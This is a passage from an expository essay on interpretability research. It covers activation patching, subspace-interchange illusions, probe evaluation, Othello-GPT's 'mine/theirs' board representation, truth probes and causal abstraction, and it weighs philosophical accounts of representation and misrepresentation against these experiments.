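It is also unclear whether the answers changed in the expected way. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 710 "True" answers changed to "False" (about 12%), and 4 of the 90 "False" answers changed to "True" (about 4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which means the model became better at following the instruction to answer incorrectly. If about half of the statements were true, a model that could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones should have moved towards 50% accuracy.

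Tiwari and colleagues explain the shift this way: the features had supplied evidence for "True", so removing them pushed the model towards "False". This is plausible, but removing features that only favoured the word "True" would have the same effect. The experiment shows that these features influence the answer. It gives less support to the claim that the model uses them to determine whether a statement is true. It also covers mainly one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

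### When swapping along a direction misleads

Researchers can also replace an activation with one from another input. This is an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. We might run the model on "The man with the children", save the activation at one layer, and insert it while the model processes "The men with the children". If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are", something in that activation was enough to change the predicted verb.

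Researchers often want to swap only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. Write **a** for the activation we are copying from, **b** for the one we are changing, and **v** for a direction of length one. The result is

*new activation = **b** + (**a**·**v** − **b**·**v**) **v***

This gives **b** the same component along **v** as **a** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the output in the expected way even when the network never used the information.

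For example, suppose that a layer's activation is a pair of numbers, (1,0) for every singular subject and (−1,0) for every plural one. The next step discards the first number and outputs the second. A positive output favours "is" and a negative one favours "are". In normal use the output is always 0, so this layer has no effect on the verb.

Suppose we now swap from (1,0) into (−1,0) along the direction (1,1)/√2. The two activations have components 1/√2 and −1/√2 along this direction, a difference of √2. The swap therefore adds √2 times the direction, which is (1,1), to (−1,0) and gives (0,1). The output rises from 0 to 1 and favours "is", as it would if this layer had been passing the rest of the network the information that the subject was singular. Swapping the other way gives (0,−1), which favours "are".

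The chosen direction combines a number that tracks the property but has no effect with a number that could have an effect but never varies. The difference in the first number tells the swap how far to move, and moving along the diagonal changes the second. Other interventions on (−1,0) give different answers:

| Intervention | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1,0) | 0 |
| Swap in the whole of (1,0) | (1,0) | 0 |
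| Swap along (1,1)/√2 | (0,1) | 1 |
| Set the first number to zero | (0,0) | 0 |
| Delete the direction (1,1)/√2 | (−0.5,0.5) | 0.5 |
| Add (0,1) | (−1,1) | 1 |

Deleting a direction can therefore mislead in the same way as swapping along it, depending on how researchers chose the direction. Subtracting the average plural activation from the average singular one gives (2,0), which points along the first number only, so testing it would correctly show no effect. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search will favour the diagonal.

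Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a typical sentence from the task, Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They searched one MLP layer, which earlier research had given no significant role in the task, for a direction that carried the order of the names. Within an MLP, the model reduces a list of 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the longer list have no effect on the result.

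Swapping the layer's activation along the identified direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Removing the part of the direction that the next step ignores shrank this reduction to 13.5%, and swapping the layer's entire activation made the preference 8% stronger. A direction with a larger effect could be found even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so it is hard to attribute the effect to anything the layer had learned.

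In their successful example, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average it came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention components ignore, and 123.6% when they swapped the whole activation. The direction was also close to the one those components were most sensitive to. Agreement between several tests like these is much better evidence that the network uses the information than a single large effect.

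Researchers can alter a model's weights so that it gives a different location for the Eiffel Tower, and the same arithmetic may explain why this often works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that such edits closely resemble an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention lost almost all its effect once they removed the part of it that doesn't influence the layer's output. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a model stores a fact.

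### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are facts about the network's geometry, and that the test for illusions would rule out good directions.

Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used themselves. It turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number therefore carries the input to the output. Yet part of its direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we run the network on an input of 1 but replace the third number with its value for an input of 5, the output becomes 5, as it should. If we make the swap using only the remaining part, the output becomes 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so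 the direction fails the test even though the network uses it.

This shows that the test isn't decisive on its own. But the example differs from the GPT-2 case because swapping all three numbers in the small network also changes the output to 5, whereas swapping the MLP layer's whole activation in GPT-2 didn't push the model towards the other name at all.

Wu and colleagues could answer that the layer contains two signals that cancel out. The two-number case can also be described this way, with the sum of the two numbers as one signal and their difference (the first minus the second) as the other. Both are 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and the output is half the sum minus half the difference. On this description, the network uses both signals, and they always cancel. The diagonal swap changes the sum but not the difference, which reveals what each does separately.

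Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible but think it implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need to contain a pair of signals that cancel. The result with random weights supports their view. Even if the description is right, the layer doesn't affect the choice of verb on any ordinary input, so it doesn't meet Harding's criterion of helping the system to perform its task.

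Wu and colleagues also say that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that real inputs produce. This is true when we swap a whole activation, but swapping along one direction can leave that range. In the two-number network, for example, it can produce (0,1), which no input produces.

Their objection to the size of the GPT-2 result is stronger. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts half the preference still matters. The objection also applies less to Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts, where swapping along one direction often did change the answer, and the effect disappeared when they removed the ineffective part of that direction.

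### Removing, swapping and adding

If removing information makes the output worse in the expected way, and comparable random removals don't, the network was probably depending on that information on the tested inputs. Such a result is the most direct evidence for Harding's second criterion.

A swap tests a more specific prediction. Many kinds of damage could leave a model undecided between "is" and "are", but few would make it switch confidently to "are" while keeping the same tense. A successful swap is therefore evidence that this part of the activation can carry the difference between the two inputs to the output. It doesn't show that the model needs this part, because another pathway might also carry that difference.

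Harding adds that what a swap can show depends on the pair of inputs, which should ideally differ in only one property. This is easy to arrange for grammatical number, as with "man" and "men", but hard for sarcasm. The swap is also informative only if the model represented the other input correctly. If it had represented "The men with the children" as a singular subject, inserting that activation would not show what a plural representation does.

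Adding a direction to the activation, known as steering, supports a weaker claim. The researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *α***v**, where *α* sets the strength, and checks whether the output shifts as *α* grows. A shift shows that the direction can be used to control the model. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, or even that the direction carries information. In the two-number case, adding (0,1) makes the model favour "is" even though the second number is always 0 for real inputs.

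The direction might also combine several concepts. A vector that makes a model more polite could be increasing formality, agreement and length together. Showing that the model itself uses the direction for politeness would require other evidence, such as that activations along the direction vary with politeness in ordinary text and that removing this variation changes how polite the replies are.

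### From association to counterfactual

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching evidence to claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activation predicts whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. This association doesn't show that the layer helps to produce refusals, because something in an earlier layer, such as a signal that the prompt mentions a weapon, might affect both the activation and the refusal by separate routes.

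If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, this intervention is evidence of the change's average effect on the tested prompts. It doesn't establish that we have found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

A counterfactual claim is about a particular case. An example is the claim that if a certain activation had been different, the model would have refused a prompt that got around its refusals. "The model chose 'is' here because it represented the subject as singular" is also a counterfactual claim.

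In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. For instance, papers used the word "encodes" for results from activation patching, or called a group of components "the circuit" for a behaviour after showing only that it was one way to influence it. The count depends on how strong a claim the researchers took each verb to make, and they acknowledge that some of the verbs may just be conventions of the field, so it is better evidence that the language is ambiguous than that half the findings are wrong.

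Joshi and colleagues also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This needs some qualification for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it. Their own formula for showing that a component is necessary sets its activation to zero and compares the outputs for the same input, which anyone with access to the network can do.

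It is harder to decide which change corresponds to the counterfactual, in which the activation at "children" does not represent the subject as singular. We could set the activation's position along the chosen direction to zero, to the average over many sentences, or to the value for a plural subject, and the network might respond differently to each. Joshi and colleagues say that a claim of necessity requires a model of what stays fixed, which is close to Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged. We can learn what each replacement does by running the network again, but not which one removes only the representation.

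## Error, and which of several concepts is represented

Suppose the model continues "The man with the children" with "are", and an intervention shows that this choice depended on the activation at "children". The activation may have wrongly represented the subject as plural. Or it may only ever have represented whether the nearest noun was plural. In that case the activation was correct, since "children" is plural, and the model's mistake was using it to choose the verb.

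The information and the causal effects might be the same under both explanations, but the activation misrepresented something only under the first. Harding's remaining criterion, that an activation must be able to misrepresent the property, therefore bears on what the activation represents. If nothing could count as the activation misrepresenting the subject's number, it is hard to see what would make it represent that number and not something that usually accompanies it.

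### Dogs, and horses on dark nights

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the general problem, known as the disjunction problem, in 1987. As Landau and Keren explain it, the naive view is that a brain state represents dogs because dogs cause it. But a horse in poor light might cause the same state. We want to call that a mistake, but if a state represents whatever causes it, this one correctly represents dog-or-horse-in-the-dark. We can redescribe any error this way, by adding its cause to the list of things the state represents, so the state can never be wrong.

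Measuring the correlation more carefully doesn't determine which concept the state represents. If dogs cause the state 98% of the time and horses 2% of the time, that is what we should expect from a dog state with a 2% error rate, but also from a dog-or-horse-in-the-dark state in a place where few horses are out at night.

We also have to choose which link in the causal chain the brain state represents. The dog reflects a pattern of light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the brain state. The state correlates with all of these, probably most closely with the image. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it acquired the function of indicating, and error is possible because the state can fail to perform that function.

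The same problem arises for a feature in a language model. A feature might be active on documents about lawsuits, which often contain the word "plaintiff" and are often in formal legal prose. Nearly all of the fifty passages that activate it most may have the topic, the word and the style together. The feature could stand for any of these, or for "at least one of the three", in which case none of the fifty would be an error.

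The researcher could separate these readings with passages that each fit only one of them: a chatty account of a friend's court case that avoids the word "plaintiff", a crossword answer that reads "plaintiff", and the rules of a pub quiz written like a contract. If only the quiz rules activate the feature, style is the best reading. If all three passages do, the feature might represent "at least one of the three", or it might represent lawsuits and often activate by mistake. Examining how later layers use the feature would then help. If its activity on the quiz rules makes the model predict judges and verdicts that never appear, the later layers are processing the quiz as a lawsuit, which makes the model's predictions worse.

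### Correcting the state

Roughly, Harding holds that an activation misrepresents an input if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. Her test uses inputs that the model gets wrong. We change the activation so that it represents the property correctly, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the output improves as we would expect.

She gives a made-up example in which BERT's task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Suppose a probe at that word gives "verb" 80% and "noun" 20%. Write *p* for the true label, *g* for the probe, *h* for the activation and *a(h)* for the corrected activation. The correction has to satisfy

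*D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because "noun" is certainly the right label, the divergence is the same as the probe's loss. Raising the probability of "noun" from 20% to 90% lowers it from about 2.3 bits to 0.15. As with the test of use, this must hold for every plausible probe, and probes for other properties should barely change. If BERT now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the explanation has passed the test.

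The test might pass for the wrong reason, because a change that made BERT more likely to accept any sentence would have the same effect. A useful check would be to make the same correction in "John danced waltzes across room the". Treating "waltzes" as a noun shouldn't make that sentence acceptable, because its word order is still wrong.

When an activation misrepresents a property, activations at that layer generally carry information about the property, but this one is misleading. The cause could be a fault in the earlier layers or an unusual input that those layers processed normally. Some philosophers would not count the second case as misrepresentation.

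Copying in an activation from another sentence can't replace this test, since the model may have misrepresented that sentence too.

### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves misrepresentation out of his criteria. He counts a state as representing something if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He claims that these four conditions are together sufficient, but he doesn't claim that all four are necessary.

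Yetman argues from maps of Toronto. Someone who follows an accurate map in the usual way will reliably arrive, but someone who lines up its compass backwards will reliably get lost. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still serve a driver who stays on them. So whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure, and Yetman concludes that we needn't include misrepresentation in the criteria. He adds that knowledge can't be false, yet we wouldn't want to deny that it's representational.

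The maps show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't show that a representation could be incapable of inaccuracy. The highway map has errors, and Harding's criterion requires only that such errors be possible. Knowledge isn't a clear exception either, because someone who knows that a shop is open has a belief that would have been false if the shop had closed early.

The examples are a bigger problem for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets on the highway map wouldn't help the driver, and if a driver had learned to allow for an error, correcting it could make things worse. The later layers of a network might similarly ignore an error in an earlier layer, or have adapted to it during training. So an activation may have misrepresented the property even if correcting it doesn't improve the output. Harding allows for this when she says that misrepresentation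 typically, but not always, makes performance worse.

Yetman also objects to defining representation relative to one task, because a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. This is a fair reason to test a state on several tasks. But Harding's stipulated task also determines which outputs are better, so a general account would need another way to determine this.

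### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of two readings for one set of activations comes from Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as "E3", with no board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next move.

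The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained another model only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and tested it on the full range of games. That model still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorising lists of moves can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues next trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% or more for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form. However, the probe might have been computing the board itself rather than reading it from the activations, a worry that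 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of as black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly on the same model.

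| Probe | Lowest layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

To see why the labels matter, let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then *m*, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", is

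*m = c × t*

Any two of *m*, *t* and *c* determine the third. If the model represents *m* and whose turn it is, *t*, its activations carry full information about colour, *c*. A nonlinear probe can recover *c* from *m* and *t*, but a linear probe can't, because *c* is their product. Li and colleagues report that "empty" is the right answer for about 53% of squares. A probe that identified every empty square but classified disc colour at chance would therefore score about 76%, close to what the linear black-and-white probe achieved.

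Both teams also changed the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them in small steps until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction at each layer. This reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

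### What the better fit proves

An intervention on a single board can't show whether a direction represents "black" or "mine". If black is about to move, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "theirs" to "mine", and the same moves become legal. Researchers can distinguish the two only by using the same direction on both players' turns. A direction for "black" should produce a black disc whoever is about to move, while a direction for "mine" should produce a black disc on black's turn and a white one on white's. Nanda and colleagues used the same "mine" direction throughout, and an average of 0.10 errors would be hard to get if it worked for only one player.

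Nanda and colleagues found further evidence for this in attention components that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives a reason to expect this: the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that in earlier work on chess models, linear probes also succeeded for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

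*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later tested whether the network held a second copy of the board. It deleted the directions that a 99.4% accurate probe relied on and trained a new probe, which was 33% accurate. This is good evidence against another linear copy, though a nonlinear one could have survived.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisits the Othello probes as part of a more general proposal about probe scores. He compares each score with a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it:

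*share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

A score of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from floor to ceiling if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but five-sixths of the way if they are 0.1 and 0.7. For Othello, the floor could be the score obtained by assuming that every disc keeps the colour it had when it was placed. A probe that scored no higher than this would not show that the model keeps track of flips. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies, including the one on Othello, against floors computed from the input text alone. He reports that some of their claims hold up, while the text itself largely explains others.

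All this makes "mine" a much better description than "black" of what the linear directions represent, but it doesn't show that "mine" is exactly right. Nanda and colleagues describe their labels in terms of odd and even moves, with black counting as "mine" on odd ones. But an Othello player with no legal move has to pass, and the model's 60 tokens are all squares, so passes don't appear in the list of moves. After a pass, the player about to move is no longer the one the odd-or-even rule predicts. Testing the directions on those boards could show whether they represent "belongs to the player about to move" or "belongs to whoever usually moves at this point in the list".

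The board might not fully explain the model's moves either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Changing the model's representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions as expected, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model may have several mechanisms, some of which don't need the complete board. *MetaOthello* (2026) offers another way to separate hypotheses. It uses training on several sets of rules under which the same moves produce different boards, so a probe that only recovered the list of moves could not tell those boards apart.

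### Truth, popular opinion and belief

In Othello, the researchers could calculate the correct board for every position and every candidate reading. The equivalent calculation is much harder for truth. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track whether a statement is true, whether most people would say it, or whether the speaker in the text believes it.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without any labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to assign a probability of truth to each version. If these are *p₊* and *p₋*, the probe's loss was

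*(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²*

The left-hand term is zero if the probabilities add up to one, as they should for an answer and its opposite. The other term is zero only if at least one of the probabilities is zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

True answers fit this pattern, but so do many other ways of labelling the answers. For any division of the questions into two groups, such as those that mention France and those that don't, a probe could assign 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" in one group and the reverse in the other, and its loss would be exactly zero. Farquhar and colleagues made this point in general form in 2023. They also added a character's opinion to the prompts and found that the method could recover that opinion instead of the right answer.

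Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes could fail on simple negations. A probe that worked on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" might not work on "Paris is not the capital of France". If it had been tracking truth, adding "not" should have reversed its output.

Better data have ruled out some of these alternatives. When Tiwari and colleagues told the model to answer incorrectly, it answered "True" to most of the statements, but the probe still separated the true ones from the false ones. The probe therefore can't simply have been reading the answer the model was about to give. But this doesn't distinguish truth from popular opinion unless the data include enough false statements that many people believe.

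Requirements for belief don't fully separate a direction for truth from one for popular opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein published four requirements in 2025, which Yetman lists as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence roughly means consistency between related statements, such as a claim and its negation, and uniformity means that this consistency holds across subjects. A direction for popular opinion could do well on both. It would also be accurate on ordinary facts, and less accurate only where most people are wrong.

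It is possible to write statements that isolate each reading. If we assume that most people think bats are blind, these would work:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Does the speaker believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bats can see", from a liar who thinks they are blind | Yes | No | No |
| "Bats are blind", from a zoologist who is lying | No | Yes | No |
| "The Earth is flat", from someone sincere | No | No | Yes |

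### When two readings agree 95% of the time

Most datasets contain few statements like these. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 statements, and truth and popular opinion agree on 1,900 of them. On those, a probe gives the shared answer 98% of the time, or 1,862 times. On the other 100, it matches truth 20 times and popular opinion 80 times. Then

*accuracy for truth = (1,862 + 20) / 2,000 = 94.1%*

*accuracy for popular opinion = (1,862 + 80) / 2,000 = 97.1%*

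Where truth and popular opinion differ, the probe matches popular opinion four times as often as it matches truth. A researcher who scored it only against truth would report 94% and might be satisfied. Truth and popular opinion differ on only 5% of the statements, so the probe's overall scores against them could never differ by more than five points, however strongly it followed one or the other.

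The effective size of the test is the number of statements on which truth and popular opinion disagree. A set of 200 statements instead of 2,000 would include only ten of them, and a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Adding more ordinary facts wouldn't help much, so it would be better to write another hundred statements on which the two disagree.

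Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran an experiment of this kind with images. They defined 18 classes by the layout, shape and outline of the figures in them, and gave each class its own colour on 90%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They then tested the classifiers on images whose colour was unrelated to the class. After training at 99%, classifiers on top of pretrained networks were still about 75% accurate, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even at 100%, when colour predicted the class perfectly in training, these classifiers went by shape around half the time. Nothing in those training images favoured either property, so the preference for shape must have come from elsewhere, probably from pretraining.

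### When the content is indeterminate

Even after trying all this, researchers might be unable to separate two properties. Harding suggests that if we can't change the information about either one without changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

It is easy to conclude too soon that the content is indeterminate. The intervention may have been too crude, or the dataset may have contained no cases where the properties differ. For example, in most English sentences a singular subject is followed by a singular verb, but in "Ten dollars is not much", the subject has a plural noun and the verb is singular. Until someone has tested sentences like this, the content is unknown, which does not make it indeterminate.

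The case for indeterminacy is stronger when no input could distinguish the properties. Nanda and colleagues imagine a perfect model of the physical world with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. The second may seem more natural because gravity depends on the square, but no input can change one without changing the other. Both descriptions support the same predictions, so the choice matters little.

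Indeterminacy is also plausible when some claims have one property but not the other, and the network has no consistent way of handling them. If a feature follows truth on some popular mistakes and popular opinion on others, with no pattern that anyone can find, then neither "true" nor "widely believed" is the right label. "True or widely believed" would be more accurate, and it would still exclude many other readings, such as "mentions France". Anyone hoping to use the feature as a lie detector could also tell from this label that it may fail on popular mistakes.

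Yetman's conditions narrow the set of candidate concepts in a different way, by excluding properties that have no connection with the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory, but the ink has nothing to do with how anyone navigates, so the map doesn't represent it. The conditions don't help choose between two properties that would explain the behaviour equally well.

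### Detectors and concepts

A state with clear content may still be only a detector, which responds when some property is present. In 1998 Fodor argued that concepts must do more, such as combine with one another and cause thoughts. Lovering and Pavlick turned part of his account into four tests, using the same 18 classes of image. Each class had a made-up name, such as "dax" for smooth ovals in a horizontal layout. They tested five image networks by training linear classifiers on the networks' outputs, some to predict the class and others to detect a single property such as "oval".

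In one test, changing a property in the image changed the class label correctly about 98% of the time when colours were uncorrelated. Another test measured whether a property was the same across contexts. A classifier trained to recognise vertical layouts among ovals also had to recognise them among rectangles, so a detector that worked only among ovals would fail. Accuracy was about 75% when the classifier had seen one class for each property, and higher when it had seen several.

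The third test deleted one kind of property from the activations. Once layout was deleted, for instance, classifiers could no longer detect it reliably but could usually still detect shape and outline. The final test checked whether the deletion also affected the class label. Without information about layout, a network should not have been able to tell apart two classes that differed only in layout. All five networks failed this test because the class labels remained far too accurate.

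Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the network might represent "horizontal oval" as a unit in addition to its parts, with the class label depending only on the unit. The failure could also be due to their deletion method, which removed only one direction at a time and damaged everything when they repeated it. They also trained their own classifier to predict the class, so this is weaker evidence about how the networks use the properties than an intervention on a network's own later layers would be.

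They also compared individual mistakes. If the network uses properties to identify the class, then when it mistakes an oval for a rectangle, it should call a "dax" by the name of the matching rectangular class. At each layer, they combined the outputs of the property classifiers into a predicted class and compared it with the prediction of a classifier trained on the class directly. The two predictions had similar error rates, but in most of the networks their mistakes differed until the final layer. This is weak evidence against a causal link, since two classifiers that are both guessing will also disagree.

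Reuse is also an open question for Othello-GPT. The probes find a separate "mine" direction for each square, which could mean 64 unrelated detectors or a single concept that the model combines with different squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) addresses this with probes that treat the square and the disc's owner as distinct concepts. A strong test would learn the code for "mine" on some squares and use it to change the represented owner of a disc on the others.

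## Matching a network to an algorithm, and the problem of too many matches

Researchers can also start with an algorithm for the whole task. To choose the verb after "The man with the children", a simple algorithm would find the subject, decide whether it is singular, and pick the verb that agrees. If the network carries out this algorithm, some part of it must perform the middle step, which is a reason to say that this part represents the subject as singular. On this view, an inner state gets its content from its place in a computation. Philosophers call views of this kind conceptual role semantics.

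In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work out what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents and ask only about the states in between.

### Two shapes and two faces

Their main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. In their version, someone sees two shapes followed by two faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs contain identical items or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Two squares and two smiles get a "yes", as do a square and a diamond with a frown and a smile. A square and a diamond with two smiles get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons have not succeeded.

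The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *S* is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and *F* is defined the same way for the faces. The answer is "yes" if *S = F*.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small hand-built network for the task. If we write a square or a smile as 1 and a diamond or a frown as 0, the input is four numbers, *x₁* to *x₄*. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer has four units:

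*h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)*

*h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)*

So *h₁ + h₂* is the size of the difference between the shapes, and *h₃ + h₄* is the size of the difference between the faces. The next layer compares them:

*k₁ = ReLU((h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)), k₂ = ReLU((h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂))*

*k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄*

The output is

*Y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)*

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no". Here are three inputs:

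| Input | *x₁* to *x₄* | *h₁* to *h₄* | *k₁* to *k₄* | *Y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares, two smiles | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Square and diamond, two smiles | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Square and diamond, frown and smile | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

(The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a misprint. With that sign, the bottom input would give 1.98 and the answer would be "no".)

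The units *h₃* and *h₄* together play the role of *F*. Both are 0 when the faces match, and one of them is 1 when the faces differ. Neither could do this alone, since *h₃* is 0 both for two smiles and for a frown followed by a smile. So if anything in this network represents the faces as matching, it is the pair of units.

### When an algorithm matches a network

To test the match, we can change something inside the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. Or we can translate the change, make it in the algorithm, and run that. If both routes always lead to the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols:

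*τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))*

- *L* is the network (the "low-level" system) and *H* is the algorithm (the "high-level" one).
- *i* is an intervention on the network, and *L_i* is the network with that intervention in place. Supplying an input counts as an intervention too.
- *Run* computes the value of every variable, including the intermediate ones.
- *τ* translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm.
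- *ω* translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

For example, suppose we give the network two squares and two smiles, but set *h₃* and *h₄* to 0 and 1, their values for a frown followed by a smile. Then *k₁* to *k₄* become 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output is 0.01. We use *τ* to translate this state into *S* = 1, *F* = 0 and the answer "no". We use *ω* to translate the intervention into fixing *F* at 0 in the algorithm. Running the algorithm on the same squares and smiles with *F* fixed at 0 also gives *S* = 1, *F* = 0 and "no".

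*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where each variable is in the network. Researchers therefore usually also require each variable to have a separate group of units, which is called constructive abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that any translation of this kind is a combination of ignoring some variables, grouping others and merging values. In the example, we ignore the whole second layer, group *h₃* with *h₄*, and merge the two ways the faces can differ.

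The values we merge affect what we say a state is about. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it would be misleading to say it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

The translation can also leave some states out. Geiger and colleagues count the faces as matching whenever *h₃* and *h₄* are equal. If we forced both units to 1, this rule would give "the faces match", but the rest of the network would respond as though they differed. No input sets both units to 1, so swapping in their joint values from another input can't either. The match therefore holds for those swaps but not for every change we could make.

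### What the match says about content

Geiger and colleagues apply Harding's three criteria to *F*. *F* carries information about whether the faces match, and the algorithm uses that information to get the answer. *F* can also misrepresent the faces. If both are smiling and we set *F* to 0, its value is wrong, and the answer usually will be too. They suggest that the corresponding part of the network inherits this content.

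But a trained network rarely matches an algorithm exactly. *Causal Abstraction* allows approximate matches, measured by how far apart the two sides of the equation are on average. One of its examples compares ordinary addition with an algorithm that adds only the tens. For 27 + 15, the algorithm gives 20 + 10 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The algorithm is off by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45% of pairs, so its average error is 4.5.

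Approximate matches raise the disjunction problem again. Suppose a network answers correctly except for one pair of different faces, which it processes as matching. We could say the network misrepresents that pair, or we could write a slightly different algorithm that fits the network perfectly, with a variable for "the faces match or are this particular pair".

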